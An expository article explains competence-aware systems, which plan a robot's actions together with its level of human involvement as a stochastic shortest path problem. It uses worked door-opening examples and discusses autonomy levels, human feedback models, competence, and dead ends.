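# Competence-Aware Systems: Planning a Robot's Actions and Its Level of Autonomy as One Stochastic Shortest Path Problem

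## Planning for a robot that can call on a human

A competence-aware system (CAS) is a mathematical model for planning the behaviour of a robot that can get help from a person. Solving the model gives an action for every situation the robot may meet and the level of human involvement in carrying out that action. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues introduced the model in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), where they tested it on simulated delivery and driving problems. The same six authors described it more fully in *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022). The model combines the stochastic shortest path problem, a standard tool for planning under uncertainty, with research on machines that can do only part of their work alone.

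### Shortest paths when actions can fail

In the ordinary shortest path problem, a traveller looks for the shortest route to a destination through a network of links with given lengths. In a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), each action, such as taking a link, can lead to one of several places with known probabilities, and the aim is to reach the goal at the least expected total cost. The ordinary problem is the special case in which every action has a single certain outcome.

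Basich and colleagues write an SSP as six parts, ⟨S, A, T, C, s₀, G⟩:

- S is a finite set of states, the situations the robot can be in.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, always a positive number. It might stand for minutes or for battery charge.
- s₀ is the state in which the robot starts.
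- G is the set of goal states.

The robot always knows which state it is in, and the probabilities depend only on that state and the chosen action, not on how the robot got there. Anything else that affects the outcome must be included in the state. Eaton and Zadeh, who first posed the problem in 1962, did this for a pursuer trying to intercept a randomly moving target. They treated the positions of the pursuer and the target as one state, which turned the chase into a trip to a fixed destination. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who counted three earlier names for the problem, introduced the present one in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991).

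A fixed list of moves cannot solve an SSP, because a move may fail and leave the robot somewhere the list does not cover. The solution is a policy, written π: a rule that gives the action to take in every state. Each policy has a value function V, the expected total cost of reaching a goal from each state, and V satisfies

$$V(s) = C(s, \pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\,V(s')$$

The first term is the cost of the next action. The sum is the expected cost of everything after it, averaged over the states the action may lead to. V is zero at a goal because the trip is over. An optimal policy has the lowest V.

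An invented example illustrates the equation. A robot in a hall has to deliver a parcel to an office. A door opens straight from the hall into the office, but it sticks. A corridor with a bend also leads round to the office. Costs are in minutes.

| State | Action | Cost | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Push the door | 2 | Office with probability 0.5, otherwise still the hall |
| Hall | Take the corridor | 4 | Bend |
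| Bend | Drive on | 2 | Office |

If the robot takes the corridor, the step from the bend to the goal adds 2, so V(bend) = 2 and V(hall) = 4 + 2 = 6. If it follows the policy of pushing the door, a failed push leaves it in the hall, so V(hall) appears on both sides of the equation: V(hall) = 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × V(hall). Solving this gives V(hall) = 4, which is lower than 6, so pushing the door is the better policy.

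Pushing the door is faster only on average. One time in eight, the first three pushes all fail, and the robot is still in the hall after six minutes, the time the corridor would have taken. The optimal policy is then to push again, because the robot is in the same state as at the start and the time already spent doesn't affect the expected time remaining. If the door opens only one time in four, the expected time for pushing rises to 8 minutes and the corridor becomes the better choice. The two options have the same expected time when the door opens one time in three.

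A problem with three states can be solved by hand. For larger problems the usual method is value iteration, which *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes in its standard form. It starts with an estimated cost of zero for every state, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the current estimates, using the lowest-cost action each time. For the door that opens half the time, the estimate for the hall runs 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and converges to 4. For the door that opens one time in four, it runs 2, 3.5, 4.6, 5.5 and then stays at 6. Pushing has a lower estimated cost than the corridor for the first four rounds, because the early estimates leave out most of the pushes to come, and the corridor becomes the lower-cost choice in the fifth. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that the procedure converges to the one correct answer, provided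 that some policy is sure to reach the goal from every state and that any policy without this property has infinite cost from at least one state.

All this assumes the probabilities are known. Much current work on SSPs drops that assumption. The algorithm in *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), for instance, has to learn the probabilities by acting. Basich and colleagues keep the assumption for the physical world. Their robot has a complete description of its surroundings and of what its actions do there, but it has to learn how the person will respond.

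### Plans with and without people in them

The robot in the example may be unable to open the door, even though a person could open it at once. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may need human intervention to achieve its goals. He points out that many machines people call autonomous fit this definition. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may need a person to free it when it gets stuck in a tight corner. CoBot, an office robot that Veloso and colleagues built to fetch and deliver things, has no arms, so somebody has to put each object in its basket.

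Zilberstein gives three reasons why a machine may need a person. The person may be better at observing the situation, as a driver often is. The person may be able to do something the machine cannot, such as climb stairs. Or both may be able to attempt an action, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it, but differ in skill. The last case is harder to plan for. If a robot cannot climb stairs, that action is left off its list, but if it can grip the bulb and breaks one in five, the planner must decide whether the robot should try or call a person.

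He then divides semi-autonomous systems by whether their plans include human actions. In a type I system, the machine is the only actor in its model of the world, so its plan leaves out human intervention. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is type I because its model doesn't include the possibility of a person carrying it to another floor. The Mars rover Curiosity is also type I, even though it gets a great deal of human help. When it detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode, reports to Earth and waits while engineers work out a new plan, but its own planning doesn't include that help. A type II system's plan includes human actions and the uncertainty about them. For example, a vacuum cleaner's plan could include texting its owner "please move me to floor 2" and waiting.

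If the door in the hall opens one time in four, the best plan without help is the corridor, which takes 6 minutes. Suppose the robot can also message somebody at a nearby desk and wait 3 minutes, with a probability of 0.75 that the person comes and opens the door. If nobody comes, the robot is still in the hall and can try again, so the expected time is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 minutes. A type II planner finds this plan, but a type I planner cannot because its model does not include the action of messaging somebody.

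So far the plan has not counted the person's time, so the robot will send a message every time it comes to the door. Suppose instead that each message counts as 1 minute of somebody's attention, answered or not. The expected cost of asking rises to 5.3, which is still better than the corridor. At 2 minutes a message it is 6.7, and the robot should take the corridor instead. The switch comes at 1.5 minutes. Whoever sets the number of minutes per message decides how often the robot interrupts people, so that number matters as much to the plan as the stickiness of the door.

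Waymo's self-driving taxis are an example on a larger scale. They treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote human assistant first. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and their requests for confirmation came in a concentrated spike. A backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to existing congestion. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is enough when requests are rare and scattered. When hundreds of cars meet the same difficulty within an hour, each request causes a much longer delay than usual, and a car whose rule for asking ignores the wait will keep asking. Waymo responded by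 giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such fleets depend on people in ordinary conditions. In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven self-driving companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven use remote assistants, but none would disclose how often the assistants step in.

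Where human help is available, a crude estimate of it is better than the prediction built into a type I plan, which is that nobody will ever help. Zilberstein concedes most of the case against putting people into the plan, which is that nobody can model them well. No complete working model of human cognition exists. People get better at a task with practice, sometimes quickly. They need time to switch from what they were doing, and more time when they are tired, and even skilled people make mistakes or answer late. A probability of 0.75 that somebody comes to the door is a crude summary of all this.

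Researchers had already tried to measure the burden that robots place on people. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot's request before its performance drops below some threshold, and bother cost measures how often or for how long the robot asks. In 2015, Zilberstein found that there was still no way to plan a whole task that kept this burden low while respecting the limits on when and how control can change hands. The CAS model penalizes the burden but does not model the handover itself.

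### Degrees of involvement

In the hall example, the person either stays at the desk or comes and opens the door, but real arrangements include options in between. Somebody can watch the robot push the door and step in if it goes wrong, or can approve the attempt beforehand. Adjustable autonomy is a system's ability to change how much it does on its own while it carries out a plan. Often this works by imposing or lifting constraints on what the system may do without a person. It differs from mixed-initiative control, in which either the human or the machine may take the lead during the work. Basich and colleagues adopt a version of adjustable autonomy in which an automated planner divides the work between the human and the machine.

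Many designs of this kind sort the possible arrangements into a short list of levels. The most familiar list is the one for cars in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). A level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment rather than to the car, so a driver who switches adaptive cruise control on and off moves the same car between Level 1 and Level 0. SAE also defines the levels by the roles that the human and the system are supposed to play, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver.

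A planner needs to predict what the person will actually do, including when they are inattentive. It also needs to be able to choose the level of autonomy, whereas the SAE scale only classifies a feature that someone has already engaged. Basich and colleagues therefore define a level of autonomy as a set of constraints on how the robot may carry out an action, tied to a particular form of human involvement. Their standard list has four levels, ranging from a human doing the job to the robot acting alone. An ordinary policy specifies only whether the robot in the hall should push the door or take the corridor, while a policy for a competence-aware system (CAS) also specifies how much human involvement to use.

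## The competence-aware system: an action and a level at every step

Basich and colleagues build a competence-aware system out of three smaller models. The domain model describes the robot's surroundings and what the robot can do in them. The autonomy model specifies the levels of autonomy, the situations in which the robot may use each one, and the cost of using it. The feedback model predicts how the person will respond and assigns a cost to that person's effort. Together they form a larger SSP, whose solution gives an action and a level for every state.

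In an invented example, a robot in a hall has to get into an office. When it pushes the door by itself, the door opens nine times in ten. A person can always open it. This person has some doubts about the robot, so they refuse three in ten of its requests to push the door, and when they watch it push, they take over three times in ten.

### What the robot can do and what it may do

The domain model is an ordinary SSP, ⟨S, A, T, C, s₀, G⟩. For the door, T(hall, open, office) = 0.9, T(hall, open, hall) = 0.1 and C(hall, open) = 1 minute. T describes the robot working alone, and the model does not include the person. A robot with only this model would be type I in Zilberstein's classification and would keep pushing the door until it opened.

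The autonomy model has three parts, ⟨L, κ, μ⟩. L is the finite set of levels. The standard list has four:

| Symbol | Level | How the door gets opened |
|---|---|---|
| l₀ | No autonomy | The person opens it, by hand or by steering the robot |
| l₁ | Verified autonomy | The robot asks first and pushes only if the person approves |
| l₂ | Supervised autonomy | The robot pushes while the person watches, ready to take over |
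| l₃ | Unsupervised autonomy | The robot pushes alone |

Designers can use a different list, with more or fewer levels. Basich and colleagues ranked all the levels from lowest to highest in 2020, but in 2022 they required only a partial order, in which some pairs of levels have no ranking. One level ranks below another only if their expected costs compare the same way on every task. For example, help from a remote operator might have a lower expected cost at some doors and help from a passer-by at others, in which case neither level ranks higher. The order determines which levels are neighbours, and a robot that tries a new level moves to a neighbouring one.

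κ, the autonomy profile, is the set of levels that the robot may currently use for each action in each state. If κ(hall, open) = {l₀, l₁, l₂}, the robot may call the person, ask permission or push under supervision, but it may not push the door unwatched. In the 2022 version, the set can also depend on the level the robot has just been using.

Basich and colleagues give four kinds of reason for leaving a level out of κ, the set of permitted levels, with examples from driving. A legal constraint might forbid a car from driving itself in a school zone. A technical constraint might forbid it from driving itself in snow, which interferes with its perception. An ethical constraint might forbid the car from handing control to a drowsy driver. Tentative constraints hold only for a time, while the person gets used to the robot or the robot learns its surroundings. The drowsy-driver constraint removes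 the level with the most human involvement and leaves the more autonomous ones, so κ can exclude low levels of autonomy as well as high ones.

μ, the cost of autonomy, is the system's own cost of operating at a level or of changing levels. It comes on top of the cost C of the action. A car that needs approval from a remote operator has to wait for one to become free, and that wait belongs in μ. If one level calls for more detailed sensing than another, the extra battery charge belongs there too. During the San Francisco power cut, the wait for Waymo's remote assistants grew sharply within a day, so a μ based on ordinary days would have made asking look much cheaper than it was.

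### What the person will do

The feedback model has four parts, ⟨Σ, λ, ρ, τ⟩. Σ is the set of signals that the robot can receive from the person. The standard model has four:

| Symbol | Signal | What the person does | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊕ | Approval | Says yes or presses a button | Verified |
| ⊖ | Disapproval | Says no or presses a button | Verified |
| ⊘ | Override | Takes control while the robot is acting | Supervised; in 2022 also unsupervised |
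| ∅ | No feedback | Does not intervene | Supervised; in 2022 also no autonomy and unsupervised |

Each signal has a fixed form that the robot can recognise. In a car, for example, an override is any braking, accelerating or steering by the driver while the car has control. Signals can also be implicit, such as a facial expression or a change of posture. Basich and colleagues chose a short list of distinct signals over numerical ratings or full demonstrations because a robot can store them compactly and connect them with the person's intention with little ambiguity. Verified autonomy always produces a yes or a no, so the list has no signal for an unanswered request. A designer can include the usual delay in μ, but would have to add a signal to represent silence.

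λ, the feedback profile, is the probability of each signal, given the state, the action, its level and the previous level. For the door, λ(⊖) = 0.3 under verified autonomy and λ(⊘) = 0.3 under supervision. The remaining 0.7 is the chance of approval in the verified case and of no feedback in the supervised case.

τ, the human transition function, is the probability of each next state when the person takes control. For the door it is simple: τ(hall, open, office) = 1. In general the person need not finish what the robot started. Somebody who takes over at a stiff door might lead the robot to another entrance, and τ would then give some probability to that other place. τ depends on the state and the action but not on the level, so the model treats a person who grabs the door halfway through a push exactly like one who opens it from the start.

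ρ, the human cost, is the price on the person's time and effort. Much of it is the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. It can also reflect how demanding the help is: supervising a left turn takes about as long as making one, but the driver who makes it works harder. Basich and colleagues concede that the real cost depends on more than the present moment. People tire after taking control many times, and they get frustrated when a robot keeps switching between levels. ρ captures this only roughly, through its dependence on the previous level.

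The robot doesn't initially know the true λ and τ, so it estimates both from experience. Each response serves as a label for the state, action and level that produced it. In many methods of training robots, a person rates each action with a number, and the robot learns from the ratings which actions are good. A competence-aware system uses human feedback more narrowly, in that a refusal changes only the robot's estimate of how often this person refuses.

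The 2022 paper also describes the actual person, whom Basich and colleagues call the human authority. The description includes the features of a situation that the person pays attention to, the true probabilities of the person's responses (λᴴ), and the levels that the person would ever permit (κᴴ). There is one such person, and λᴴ and κᴴ stay fixed. If the robot knew λᴴ and τ in advance, this would be an ordinary planning problem.

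### Combining the models

The combined problem is again an SSP, with a bar over each symbol to mark the larger version:

- S̄ = S × L. A state is a pair: where things stand in the world and the level at which the robot carried out its last action.
- Ā = A × L. An action is a pair: what to do and the level at which to do it.
- T̄ gives the probability of each next state. It combines T, λ and τ.
- C̄ combines the three costs C, μ and ρ into one number, most simply as a weighted sum.
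- s̄₀ is the starting state together with some initial level.
- Ḡ is the set of goals. Usually each original goal counts at every level, because it makes no difference to a delivery whether somebody was watching at the end.

In this notation, ⟨hall, l₂⟩ means the robot is in the hall and has just acted under supervision, and ⟨open, l₁⟩ means it asks for permission to open the door. With four levels, there are four times as many states and four times as many actions, so the planner has sixteen times as many state-action pairs to evaluate.

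The state has to include the last level because the person's response can depend on it. Basich and colleagues expect a person who has already been supervising to understand better what the robot is doing, and so to override it less often. Suppose the person at the door overrides three times in ten after watching the robot's previous action, but five times in ten after being called away from a desk. If the state were just "hall", the SSP could not include both probabilities. With separate states ⟨hall, l₂⟩ and ⟨hall, l₃⟩, each can have its own. The state records only the last level, so the model doesn't distinguish a person who has watched one push from a person who has watched fifty.

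Including the last level in the state also lets the planner penalize changes of level, because it can compare each new level with the last. For example, suppose a robot must pass through three doors in a row, and only the first and third need supervision. Supervising the middle door would take a minute of the person's time, so without a penalty for switching, the robot should dismiss the person after the first door and call them back for the third. That requires two changes of level. If the penalty for each change is equivalent to more than half a minute of the person's time, the robot should keep the person for all three doors.

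κ then restricts which policies the planner may choose. A policy is allowed if, in every state, the level it picks is one that κ permits for the chosen action. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among the allowed ones only. Take the hall alone, with "open" as the single action. The hall has become four states, one for each possible last level, and a policy picks one of four levels in each of them, which makes 4⁴ = 256 policies. If κ rules out unsupervised autonomy, 3⁴ = 81 remain. If κ permits only one level, a single policy remains.

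A planner will still use a level with a high cost when the alternatives are worse, but it cannot use a level that κ excludes, however much time that level would save. The initial setting of κ therefore matters. Basich and colleagues point out that permitting just one level for each action reduces the problem to the original SSP, but may exclude the best policy. Permitting every level keeps the best policy available, but planning takes longer, and the robot may act at levels that nobody wants it to use. They recommend something in between, with tighter limits where a failure would have serious consequences. The robot can later ask to have the limits widened, and the person decides.

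Some systems may not need κ. Without it, the planner can consider every level at every step and still keep to legal and ethical rules, but only if the person reliably overrides every action that would break one. Basich and colleagues describe this as a choice between having designers write the limits into κ beforehand and having operators enforce them during operation.

### Where an action leads at each level

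The level changes what can happen after the robot chooses an action. Basich and colleagues give this rule in the 2020 paper for the probability of moving from state s to state s′:

$$
\bar{T} =
\begin{cases}
\tau(s,a,s') & \text{no autonomy}\\
\lambda(\oplus)\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\ominus)\,[s=s'] & \text{verified}\\
\lambda(\varnothing)\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\oslash)\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{supervised}\\
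T(s,a,s') & \text{unsupervised}
\end{cases}
$$

The bracket [s = s′] equals 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. The formula covers only the part of the state that describes the world. The other part, the last level, is always the level the robot has just used, so it needs no probability.

With no autonomy, the person does the job, so the outcome follows τ and the door opens with probability 1.0.

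Under verified autonomy, the door opens only if the person approves, which has probability 0.7, and the push then works, which has probability 0.9. The probability that it opens is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the person refuses, the robot stays in the hall and still incurs the cost of asking. It also stays there if the person approves but the door sticks, so the probability of no progress is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

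Under supervision, the person leaves the robot alone with probability 0.7, and the door then opens with probability 0.9. With probability 0.3, the person takes over and opens it. The overall probability that the door opens is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93.

Unsupervised, the robot gets the door open with probability 0.9, exactly as in the domain model.

The person objects equally often under verified autonomy and under supervision, but the door is much more likely to open under supervision. A refusal uses up a step and leaves the robot where it was, whereas an override ends with the person opening the door. More overrides therefore raise the chance of success, and the door would always open if the person overrode every time. Frequent overrides are a problem because of their cost, which T̄ does not include.

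The supervised case uses the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not the push would have worked. A supervisor who could foresee failures would need to override only one push in ten to get the door open every time. But with an override rate of 0.1, the rule gives a success rate of 0.91, because it spreads overrides evenly over pushes that would succeed and pushes that would fail. For the model to capture this supervisor's higher success rate, the state would have to include whatever warning sign the supervisor notices.

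Basich and colleagues changed the rule in two places in 2022. An approved action now runs under supervision, so the person who said yes can still take over. And a person can now override an unsupervised robot, although nobody has to be watching it. The chances that the door opens in one step become:

| Level | 2020 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Verified | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.93 = 0.651 |
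| Supervised | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unsupervised | 0.9 | 0.9 if nobody overrides |

The figure of 0.651 assumes that a person who has just approved the push is as likely to take over as any other supervisor, which is probably too high. If they never took over after approving, the chance would be 0.63 again, and if they always did, it would be 0.7. The change to unsupervised autonomy makes little difference to this door, since a passer-by who took over one time in ten would raise the chance only from 0.9 to 0.91. Basich and colleagues expect such overrides to be rarer than under supervision, or absent. The change matters more in principle, because under the 2020 rule the person's distrust could keep the robot from using the unsupervised level but could not affect what it did at that level.

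### Competence as a property of robot and person together

The system's task is to find the best level for each action. Basich and colleagues call that level the competence of the system, written χ:

$$\chi(\bar{s}, a) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{l \in L}\; q^*(\bar{s}, (a, l); \lambda^{H})$$

Here q\* is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l now and acting optimally from then on, and argmin gives the level with the lowest cost. The calculation uses the person's true response probabilities λᴴ, not the robot's current estimate of them. In this model, competence is a level, such as "supervised", and a robot's competence can differ for each action in each state.

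The door needs some more costs before it has a competence. Suppose it leads to a laboratory where a robot may never work unattended, so the system has only the three lower levels. Every try takes a minute of the robot's time. Opening the door takes 3 minutes of the person's time, coming over to answer a request takes 2, and watching takes 1. A sudden takeover takes 4 more. The robot's minutes and the person's count equally, and the transition rule is the one from 2020. Dividing the cost of one try by the chance that the door opens gives the expected total for a robot that stays at that level until it gets through:

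| Level | Cost of one try | Expected total, person objects 3 times in 10 | Cost of one try | Expected total, person objects 6 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Verified | 3 | 4.8 | 3 | 8.3 |
| Supervised | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

The competence for this door is supervised autonomy with the person who objects three times in ten, but no autonomy with the person who objects six times in ten, even though the robot pushes the door equally well for both. With the second person, so many attempts end in a takeover that it is faster to have the person open the door from the start. A better robot would not change this, because even if its pushes never failed, supervision would take 4.4 minutes with this person, compared with 4 minutes when the person opens the door.

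Basich and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that competence is a property of the human and the robot together, and that a person who underrates the robot can lower it. They go further and write that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. The laboratory door example suggests a weaker claim. Supervision remains the lowest-cost level until the person objects about 44 times in 100, so moderate distrust raises the cost of each trip without lowering the competence.

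A good argument for letting the person's opinion count is that people can notice dangers that the robot cannot. Basich and colleagues give the examples of black ice on a pavement and an obstacle hidden in dense fog. A robot whose sensors miss the ice can still learn that the person takes over on that stretch of pavement, and can plan for it without knowing the reason. But a nervous person may take over just as often on a dry pavement. The robot then receives the same signals in both places and learns the same low competence, which prevents a fall on the ice but wastes the person's time on the dry pavement.

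Basich and colleagues also define competence this way to avoid an arbitrary threshold. Other research on intelligent systems usually defines competence as a measure of performance, such as a classifier's accuracy. A robot that opens nine doors in ten would score 0.9, but somebody would still have to choose the score below which it should ask for help. Comparing the expected costs of the levels determines whether it should ask without needing such a cut-off.

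Machine self-confidence, a measure of the robot's own ability, does need such a standard. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose five indicators, which include the outcomes the robot can expect, the quality of its planning algorithm and its past record. An outside evaluator has to supply the standard for each, and Israelsen and colleagues admit that finding people who can do this well and without bias could be a major undertaking. The indicators mainly inform a supervisor, whereas a competence-aware system uses its competence to choose what to do. In an online experiment, 255 people decided whether to send a simulated truck out on deliveries. Those who saw both the expected-outcome and planning-quality indicators completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

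Systems that monitor a learned robot controller for signs of failure also often depend on thresholds. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) hands control to an expert when a score for inconsistency in the controller's calculations exceeds a fixed value several times in a row. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when two scores, one for what the robot observes and one for the actions it generates, both exceed their thresholds. With this rule, it predicted 91% of failures. Raising the alarm when either score is too high gives earlier warnings and catches more failures, but also produces more false alarms. The paper suggests this second rule for cases where a failure could endanger people, so here too the designer takes the possible harm into account, by choosing the alarm rule.

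A measure of the robot's own ability can also work without a competence threshold. *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) defines competence as the probability of completing a task successfully. Four of its five authors also worked on the competence-aware system. The robot learns to recognise scenes in which its vision is likely to go wrong, such as obstacles without visible texture, and uses them to predict failures along a route. The planner solves an SSP that includes these failure probabilities and the cost of recovering from each kind of failure, so it can weigh a risky short route against a safe long one. The method cut navigation failures by more than 80% compared with one that only counted past failures at each place. Avoiding a threshold is therefore a reason to compare costs, but it is not by itself a reason to include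 the person's opinion in the definition of competence, for which the black ice example is a better argument.

Comparing costs also leaves some arbitrary choices, because somebody has to set the costs, as with the messages to the nearby desk. At the laboratory door, the switch comes at 44 objections in 100 if a sudden takeover counts as 4 minutes. If it counts as 6, the switch moves to 29 in 100, and the competence drops to no autonomy even with the person who objects three times in ten. But it is easier to discuss minutes of a person's time than whether a score of 0.9 is good enough.

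A system is level-optimal in a state if it takes its chosen action there at the level of autonomy that matches its competence for that action, or π\*(s̄) = (a, χ(s̄, a)). It is level-optimal as a whole if this holds in every state. In experiments, Basich and colleagues report the percentage of states where it holds, so a robot that uses the right level in 9 out of 12 states has a level-optimality of 75%.

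A robot can fall short of its competence because κ forbids the best level, since competence is defined over every level in L, including those the robot may not currently use. It can also fall short because it predicts the person wrongly. If the robot believes that the person at the laboratory door overrides six times in ten, when the rate is actually three in ten, it will call the person to open the door every time. It will then never see how seldom the person would have overridden it, so the mistake can last indefinitely. To avoid this, the robot sometimes has to try levels that do not look best on its current estimates.

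Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* that a system can become level-optimal and still have low competence if its states leave out something the person cares about. In their example, a robot gets approval at half of the closed doors it meets and disapproval at the other half. The person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one, but the robot doesn't record a door's size, so the answers look random. Until it records size, it has to plan for all closed doors as though the person were equally likely to say yes or no, and the best level under that assumption may involve far more help than the light doors need.

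## A human who always refuses: when no plan is sure to reach the goal

A competence-aware system has the form of an SSP, but it may not have a solution. The theory of SSPs relies on proper policies, which reach a goal with probability 1 from every state. Pushing the door in the hall is a proper policy even though any one push may fail, because the chance that every push has failed shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps pushing. In 2022, Basich and colleagues proved that a robot can have a proper policy when it acts alone and lose it once the model includes the person.

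### The counterexample

The system in the paper's proof has a single level of autonomy, which works like verified autonomy. The robot needs the person's approval before every action. It starts in a state that is not a goal, and the person refuses every action there.

Suppose this happens at the door that opens nine times in ten. In the domain model, the robot pushes until the door opens, which takes 1.1 minutes on average. With the person included, the 2020 rule for verified autonomy gives these probabilities for a request to open the door:

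- Reaching the office: 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0 = 0
- Staying in the hall: 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1

The person refuses every other action too, so the robot stays in the hall forever under every policy, and no policy is proper. A more capable robot would also stay there, because the rule multiplies its chance of success by zero.

This case proves that the combined model need not be a valid SSP even when the domain model is. The same failure can occur if the human refuses only at the one door on the only route to the office, and κ permits only verified autonomy there.

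An SSP is sure to have a solution under the same two conditions that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis set for value iteration:

1. At least one proper policy exists.
2. Every policy that is not proper has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

If both conditions hold, each state has a single optimal cost, and at least one optimal policy is proper. A person who always refuses breaks the first condition. The second still holds because every request has a positive cost, so asking forever has infinite cost. It would fail if waiting in the hall were free, since a robot that never moved would then have the lowest cost.

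If each request takes 3 minutes, as at the laboratory door, the value of the hall must satisfy V(hall) = 3 + V(hall), and no finite number does. Value iteration produces 3, 6, 9 and so on without end.

The first condition fails if the person never approves a request, but it can hold even if they rarely do. If they approved one request in a hundred, asking until the door opened would be a proper policy, and the model would have a solution. The expected time would be 3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9) = 333 minutes, or more than five hours. A proper policy is sure to reach the goal eventually, but it can take too long to be useful for delivering a parcel.

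### Letting the person finish the job

Basich and colleagues address this by including a level at which the person can always complete the action, possibly at a high cost. The "no autonomy" level qualifies if the person always succeeds. The domain model is a valid SSP, so it has a proper policy, and the robot can ask the person to carry out each action in that policy. With such a level available, the robot at the door gets into the office on the first try.

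This works only if someone is available every time the robot calls. The rule for no autonomy contains only τ, the result of the person's action, with no separate probability that nobody comes. A designer could include absence in τ by giving some probability to staying in the hall. If the person came four times in five, independently, calling until they came would still be a proper policy. But if the person has gone home for the night, calling again won't help.

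The person also has to be able to do the job, and κ has to let the robot hand it over. If a car may not drive itself in snow or hand control to a drowsy driver, it is no longer guaranteed to reach its goal when it is snowing and the driver is drowsy, unless it has another permitted action, such as parking until the snow stops.

Finally, the repaired model assumes that a person who refuses every request to let the robot push the door will still get up and open it whenever the robot asks. That is plausible if they refuse because they distrust the robot and would rather do the job themselves, but much less plausible if they refuse because they are busy.

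### Dead ends and safe waiting

Without such a level, a planner has to deal with dead ends. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. The robot in the counterexample starts in a dead end.

Some dead ends are avoidable. Suppose the robot can reach the office by the corridor, but the person will never let it leave the storeroom. No policy is proper, because none reaches the office from the storeroom, but a robot that starts in the hall can stay out of the storeroom. Ordinary value iteration doesn't converge here, because it keeps raising the storeroom's cost. Heuristic search algorithms update only the states that their current best plan can reach from the starting state. As the storeroom's cost grows, the plan stops including it. Basich and colleagues used one of these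 algorithms, LRTDP, in their 2022 experiments. Kolobov and colleagues warn that LRTDP may get stuck updating a dead end forever, though a small change prevents this.

If every policy risks a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost, so comparing costs no longer helps. Kolobov and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to assign failure a finite penalty. In their example, someone with an expensive concert ticket has to fly to another city that day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a cheap connecting flight might not. Missing the concert would lose only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. The second solution is for cases such as climbing Everest, where failure may mean death and no finite penalty seems right. The planner then maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to choose among policies that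 are equally likely to reach it.

A finite penalty for failure has to apply to more than dead ends. If the robot incurred the penalty D only on reaching a dead end, a state with a small chance of success could have a higher expected cost than one with no chance, because the robot would incur the cost of the attempt and then probably D as well. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the robot give up and incur D in any state where the expected cost of going on is at least D. Suppose the person at the laboratory door approves one request in ten and the robot has no other way in. Asking until the door opens takes 33 minutes on average. If a failed delivery counts as 20 minutes, the robot should give up at once, but if it counts as 60, it should keep asking.

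Zilberstein defines a dead end for semi-autonomous systems as a state from which the system cannot reach its goal even with human help. Any other state is a live state. A Mars rover in safe mode stays in a live state by keeping its battery charged and its radio working. If the battery runs out and the rover can't recharge it, the rover has reached a dead end.

Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always stays in a safe state, assuming that people may be slow but do not neglect it forever. He calls all other type II systems weak. Because a strong system has to cope with late answers and human mistakes, he suggests letting it idle to gain time and override human actions that lead to dead ends. A competence-aware system can have an idle action, but it cannot overrule the person, because Basich and colleagues assume that the human always has the final say. Zilberstein also proposes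 that the planner first secure a live state and only then reduce cost, whereas the weighted sum in a competence-aware system can trade one against the other.

A strong system can lack a proper policy. If the person always refuses, the robot in the hall can wait safely beside them but will never deliver the parcel. Assuming that people eventually respond doesn't rule this out, because this person responds every time with a refusal.

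*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) makes the idea of a strong system precise for cars that can drive themselves on only some roads. A state is live if whoever is in control, the driver or the car, can drive there. A policy is strong if it guarantees that the car stays in live states. The car may fail to hand over control because the driver is distracted or time runs out, so the guarantee depends on what happens after a failed handover. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abandon the handover safely by pulling over.

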